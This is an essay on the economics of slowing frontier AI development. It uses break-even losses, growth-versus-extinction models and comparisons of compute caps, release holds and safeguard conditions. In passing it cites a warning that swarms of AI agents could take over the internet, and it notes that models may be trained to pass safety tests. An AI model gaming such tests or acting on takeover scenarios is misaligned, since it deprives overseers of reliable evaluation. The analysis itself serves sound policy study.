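A break-even calculation avoids having to put a value on the catastrophe in advance. If a policy costs C and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by Δp, it pays for itself when the catastrophe would cause a loss greater than

L = C / Δp

In the earlier illustration, six weeks of safety work lowered a 5% risk by 0.127 percentage points. If the delay costs $5 billion, the break-even loss is $5 billion / 0.00127, or about $3.9 trillion. At $10 million a life, that equals about 390,000 deaths.

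Amodei warned in September that a swarm of agents might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the catastrophe would cost $500 billion, the delay is worth only $635 million, which is less than the losses it causes. At $10 trillion, the delay is worth $12.7 billion, well above those losses. People who agree on every fact about the delay can therefore disagree about whether it was worthwhile if they have different catastrophes in mind.

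The answer is also sensitive to how much the delay achieved.

| Assumption | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Break-even loss | Verdict if the catastrophe costs $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of safety work removes 5% of the risk | 0.03 | $17 trillion | Fails |
| A year removes 20% | 0.127 | $3.9 trillion | Passes |
| A year removes 20%, but the company makes up two of the six weeks | 0.085 | $5.9 trillion | Passes |
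| A year removes 50% | 0.38 | $1.3 trillion | Passes |

Independent evaluators may be able to confirm only part of the estimated risk reduction. The reduction is too small to measure directly, so they would have to check each step behind the estimate. If they can confirm half of it and count only that half, the break-even loss doubles to $7.9 trillion. If they can confirm only a third, the break-even loss rises to $11.8 trillion, and the delay's losses exceed its confirmed benefit even for a $10 trillion catastrophe.

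Giving no credit for the rest may be too harsh, since an improvement can be real even if nobody outside has checked it. If v is the verified share and evaluators count the remainder at a fraction w of its claimed value, the benefit is

L × Δp × [v + w(1 − v)]

If a third of the risk reduction is verified and the rest is counted at half (w = 0.5), the benefit against a $10 trillion catastrophe is about $8.5 billion, and the delay again passes the cost-benefit test. An agency should fix w before it sees the results. In this example, spending $100 million on better verification would be worthwhile, because whether the delay passes depends on how much of the reduction is verified.

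The $5 billion cost is an assumption too. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that most companies would lose little. It cites a Stanford survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, but fewer than 10% used agents in almost any given part. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* reports that the top 1% of businesses account for most of what AI companies earn from business customers. A slowdown could therefore cost a typical company little and a few heavy users a lot, in which case a survey of typical companies would miss most of the cost.

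Share prices alone don't show whether the risk reduction outweighs the losses. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning after news of its delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day. Investors may also have expected the delay to hurt rivals or customers more than it hurt Anthropic.

Even a delay that passes may not be the best way to spend $5 billion, so an evaluator should compare it with the best available alternative as well as with doing nothing. In the earlier illustration, moving enough staff to make safety work 50% faster for a year cut the risk by about 0.53 percentage points. If that also cost $5 billion, it would break even at about $950 billion.

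### Jones on growth and survival

Economists have built formal models of the same choice, mostly for much larger stakes than a six-week delay. In the simplest version of the model by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an imaginary planner chooses T, the number of years for which society uses advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a chance δ that AI kills everyone. Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023) summarises the goal as maximising the probability of survival multiplied by the utility, or well-being, that people get from consumption:

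e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT)

The planner should stop when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for additional goods. Suppose it starts at 6, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the annual risk is 1%. The right side is then 10% divided by 1%, or 10, so the planner uses AI until the value of a year of life reaches 10 years of consumption.

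How long that takes depends almost entirely on how quickly additional consumption loses its value to people. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner uses AI for 40 years, makes everyone 55 times richer and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the cumulative risk is about 4%. In both cases, the planner never uses AI if the annual risk is above 1.7%. If AI also lengthens lives, the planner accepts much more risk, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra goods do.

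This simple model's main weakness for judging a slowdown is that the annual risk never changes, so a delay only postpones the same danger and can't be worthwhile. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) adds the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. A coding error affected its original results on pauses. With the code corrected in 2025, some pause was best in certain cases. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* points out two further assumptions, that society can decide collectively and that the planner wants to maximise total well-being, neither of which describes competing companies.

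Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks instead how much to pay for safety. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. By that ratio, lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.127 percentage points would be worth about 1.7% of GDP, far more than $5 billion.

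These figures depend on the assumption that the spending reduces risk. They also apply a value inferred from how people deal with small risks to large ones, even though nobody could pay proportionally more to avoid a large risk. Platypus Economics discloses that Jones is on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, though he wrote both papers before he joined.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

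Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly different sectors of an economy should adopt a productive technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, but a sector may come to depend on the technology and be unable to stop using it after a disaster.

Acemoglu and Lensman give the condition in their online appendix. If we measure everything relative to the new technology's output, and simplify slightly, a sector should adopt when the lasting annual damage after a disaster, D, satisfies

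D ≤ 1 + (ρ − g_N) × [(1 − x)/(μλη) − x/(ρ − g_O)]

Here x is the old technology's output, μ is the current estimate of the chance that the new technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate of disasters if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't give it up afterwards. ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.

Suppose the old technology produces 80% as much as the new one, μ and η are both 50%, λ is 2%, ρ is 6% and g_O is 1%. If the new technology improves by 2% a year, a sector should adopt it when the damage would be at most 1.96 times its output. If it improves by 4%, the limit falls to 1.48. A sector with damage of 1.7 times its output should therefore adopt the slower-growing technology but wait for the faster-growing one, because damage grows along with the technology and a sector that can't escape would suffer more each year.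 If experience then halved μ to 25%, the limit for the faster-growing technology would rise to 2.28 and the sector should adopt it.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports starting with low-risk uses and expanding as evidence arrives. In it, companies adopt too quickly if they don't bear all the damage they cause, and one rule for every sector generally can't fully correct this. This is a reason to set different conditions for, say, cyberattack tools and translation.

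The model applies less well to training frontier AI systems. Society can learn something about a fixed technology from several years without a disaster, but a safe year with today's AI systems is weaker evidence about next year's. The model also concerns the use of a technology in different sectors, whereas an unreleased AI system can cause harm before any sector has adopted it.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

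The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, it would raise life expectancy as long as

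(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. On this test, even a 97% chance of extinction would be acceptable.

The answer changes when waiting makes the launch safer. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

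or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Waiting costs lives because roughly one person in 40 dies each year, so it makes sense only while safety work lowers the risk faster than that. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 5% of the risk a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
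| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |

The optimal delay is longest when the starting risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. If the work is so slow that waiting achieves too little, launching immediately can be better. Fast safety work shortens the delay because researchers finish sooner.

The best delay depends just as much on the size of the medical benefit. If success added only 20 years to life expectancy, the best delay for a 5% risk and 20% annual progress would be 1.8 years instead of none. Bostrom says that a foreseeable breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence could justify waiting as long as 50 years, but he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

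In a more detailed version, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. That favours using a safeguard condition or a release hold near the dangerous threshold over delaying pretraining early on. But the plan assumes that developers can study the system safely during the pause. The Hugging Face incident involved an unreleased prototype, so a pause after training may come too late to prevent some dangers.

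Critics object more to the values behind the model than to its math. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a fair reading of the 97% figure, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also recommends waiting for years under many assumptions and warns against drawing policy directly from its models.

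### Disputes that the models leave open

The choice of whom to count can reverse the result. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from AI with other threats to humanity's survival instead of with each person's risk of dying. In that model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly proportional rise in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% and the risk from AI starts at 5% and falls by 20% a year, humanity should wait about 11 years. Under Bostrom's formula, with the same figures for AI, the best choice is to launch at once. The disagreement is about whether a death from cancer during the wait is a loss comparable to people who might never be born.

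Even a short delay could harm people alive now by postponing medical treatments. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. If a six-week slowdown delayed treatments that would have prevented 1% of those deaths by six weeks, about 71,000 more people would die. A 0.127-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe would outweigh those deaths only if the catastrophe would kill more than 56 million people. But clinical trials and manufacturing often take longer than the AI research, and scientists could still use existing models, so the treatments might be delayed by less than six weeks or not at all.

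Very large losses can also make a policy look worthwhile when its effect is too small to detect. If a catastrophe killed everyone alive, and each life counted for $10 million, the loss would be about $82 quadrillion. A $5 billion policy would then be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by one chance in 16 million, which nobody could distinguish from no effect or from an equally small increase. An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by ranking policies by cost per percentage point of risk, which doesn't require a value for the catastrophe, and by ignoring effects that have no evidence behind them, including speculative harms from the slowdown itself. The 0.127-point reduction is about 1 in 800, a larger chance than many risks people insure against, but the estimate may be wrong.

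Gains and losses also fall on different people. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait. A young, healthy person might rationally prefer a longer delay. The result can also depend on which countries' losses an evaluator counts. If a global catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a quarter of the loss would fall on Americans, a US agency that counted only American losses would put the loss at $2.5 trillion and reject the six-week delay. An evaluator should report the results for each affected group, including foreigners, before adding them up.

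Concentrated power belongs on both sides of the calculation. A slowdown might leave a few companies or officials with control that nobody could later take away. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen, such as a national security exemption that moves AI work into the military, or a control apparatus that outlasts its purpose. If the six-week delay raised the chance of such an outcome by 0.05 percentage points, and the outcome were as bad as the catastrophe, the delay would reduce net risk by only 0.077 points, and the break-even loss would rise to $6.5 trillion.

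More competition could be dangerous as well. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each additional company leads the others to spend more on speed and less on safety. Companies may keep racing even if they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good, because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway. But if one company convincingly commits to going slower, the others slow down too. An evaluator therefore can't assume that having either more or fewer developers is good for safety. To avoid counting the same harm twice, the evaluator should record higher prices and fewer choices as losses to customers, and political control or an unsafe race as changes in risk.

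### Comparing the four policies

The entries below summarise the evidence on each policy as companies and lawmakers have usually proposed it.

| Policy | Risk reduction | Verifiability | Entrants | Prices | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 90 days | Small delay per generation; time to study each new model | Difficult: inspectors must judge which research is exempt | Little change | Smallest likely increase | Customers can still get the new model |
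| Compute cap | Uncertain; better algorithms offset some of it, and companies need not do more safety work | Fairly good with a complete list of chips | Harmful if past use sets the limits | May fall at first as chips become free | Existing models stay; new ones come later |
| Safeguard condition | Potentially the largest, if the tests measure the danger | Difficult: inspectors must test safeguards and settle disputes over thresholds | Followers can catch up to the threshold; open weights may not pass it | Keep falling below the threshold | No fixed limit on the wait above the threshold |
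| Release hold | Reduces misuse by customers; little effect on dangers inside the company | Easiest | Helps followers if only leaders wait; hurts start-ups if all must | Largest likely increase | Everyone waits, including people who would use the model well |

No policy is best in every column. The release hold is the easiest to verify but does little about unreleased models. The safeguard condition could reduce risk the most but is among the hardest to verify. Someone who applies a minimum standard for safety would probably choose the safeguard condition, while someone who cares most about not harming consumers might prefer the waiting period.

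ChinaTalk notes that the United States could also pair a release hold with limits on inputs such as compute. The limits would shrink the US lead over China, but the hold could protect some of it. Customers would bear the losses from both policies.

### Design changes that ease the tradeoffs

| Change | Entries that improve | Entries that may get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small developers | Entrants: followers avoid fixed costs and can catch up | Risk reduction: an exempt developer may reach the dangerous capability first |
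| Set an end date | Entrants and access: losses can't continue by default | Risk reduction: companies may simply wait for the rule to expire |
| Give vetted researchers early access | Access: the most valuable uses start sooner. Risk reduction: more people look for faults | Risk reduction: each added user raises the chance of a leak |
| Release a model once independent tests confirm its safeguards | Prices and access: models that are ready don't have to wait | Verifiability: developers may train models to pass the tests. Entrants: small companies may struggle to pay for testing |

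An exemption for small developers works best if it ends when a model reaches a dangerous capability, regardless of company size. Otherwise, an exempt company could cancel the policy's benefit. In the earlier illustration, the benefit of six extra weeks disappeared when a less careful developer became even slightly more likely to be first.

The drawbacks of early access for researchers are small compared with the loss it prevents. In the earlier example of a three-month hold, giving 4,000 medical researchers access after two weeks removed a third of the total loss from late access. Some of them could also report faults in the model, if the terms of access allow them to publish.

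Releasing models only once test results are verified can make a hold both shorter and safer. Suppose a developer finishes ten models, and independent testers approve six after 30 days, three after 90 days and one after 180 days. The average wait is 63 days, compared with 90 under a fixed hold, and the one model that still has a problem on day 90 stays off the market. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in a version of his model with repeated safety tests, where the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails. His hypothetical tests rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so they work better for rejecting very dangerous systems than for certifying safe ones.

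An end date matters most when a government imposes the slowdown. If a leading company slows down alone, its restraint ends when a rival catches up. A government rule can last much longer than its original purpose, and officials may keep postponing its end. But with a fixed end date, companies could stockpile chips and better algorithms, then advance suddenly when the rule expires. Ending the rule gradually, for example by raising a compute cap in steps, would reduce this risk.

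### When to extend, change or end a policy

According to Mynavi News, Amodei proposes a law that would let an agency lengthen the waiting period. Such a law should specify what evidence justifies an extension. The six-month limit suggested earlier for agreements between companies would suit a law too, and lawmakers could write the following decisions into the law.

| Finding at the review | Decision |
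|---|---|
| Independent evaluators confirm that risk fell, and a published list of unfinished safety work would benefit from more time | Extend for six months |
| Development slowed, but there was no additional safety work | Require the work or change to a safeguard condition |
| Risk fell, but a few groups bore most of the losses | Keep the policy and add exemptions or early access |
| Evaluators could not get the records they needed | Extend once, for three months, and require the company to provide the records |
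| Two reviews in a row found no verified fall in risk | End the policy |
| A developer outside the policy reached the dangerous capability | Reassess at once, and end any part that no longer delays the danger |
| The safeguards passed independent tests at the stated capability level | Let those models proceed |

Evidence for extending the policy should concern the next period, because the gains already made don't depend on the extension. Suppose each six-week period removes the same share of the remaining risk as before, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The risk reduction from the first period is worth $12.7 billion, and each later period's is worth about 2.5% less than the last. If the policy costs $5 billion every period, extensions remain worthwhile for about four years. If the cost starts at $5 billion but rises by $1 billion each period, as users fall further behind and rivals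 outside the policy catch up, the seventh period costs $11 billion and is worth about $10.9 billion. The policy should then end after six periods, or 36 weeks.

The companies under the policy should not decide whether it continues, because a leading company may want to prolong a rule that holds back its rivals, and a trailing company may want to end a rule that doesn't hold back its rivals. An outside evaluator could publish the findings, and a regulator could have 30 days to act on them or explain why it won't. The regulator also needs an emergency power to shorten or lengthen the policy between reviews, and a court should be able to check its reasons soon afterwards.

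A government could end a slowdown but keep some of the measures that supported it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue for preserving society's ability to respond to transformative AI, since technology often moves faster than law. For example, a government could lift a compute cap but keep the chip records, the incident reports and the legal power to restore the cap if a new model crossed a stated threshold. Those powers would need their own expiry date, because a regulator could misuse them even when no slowdown was in force.
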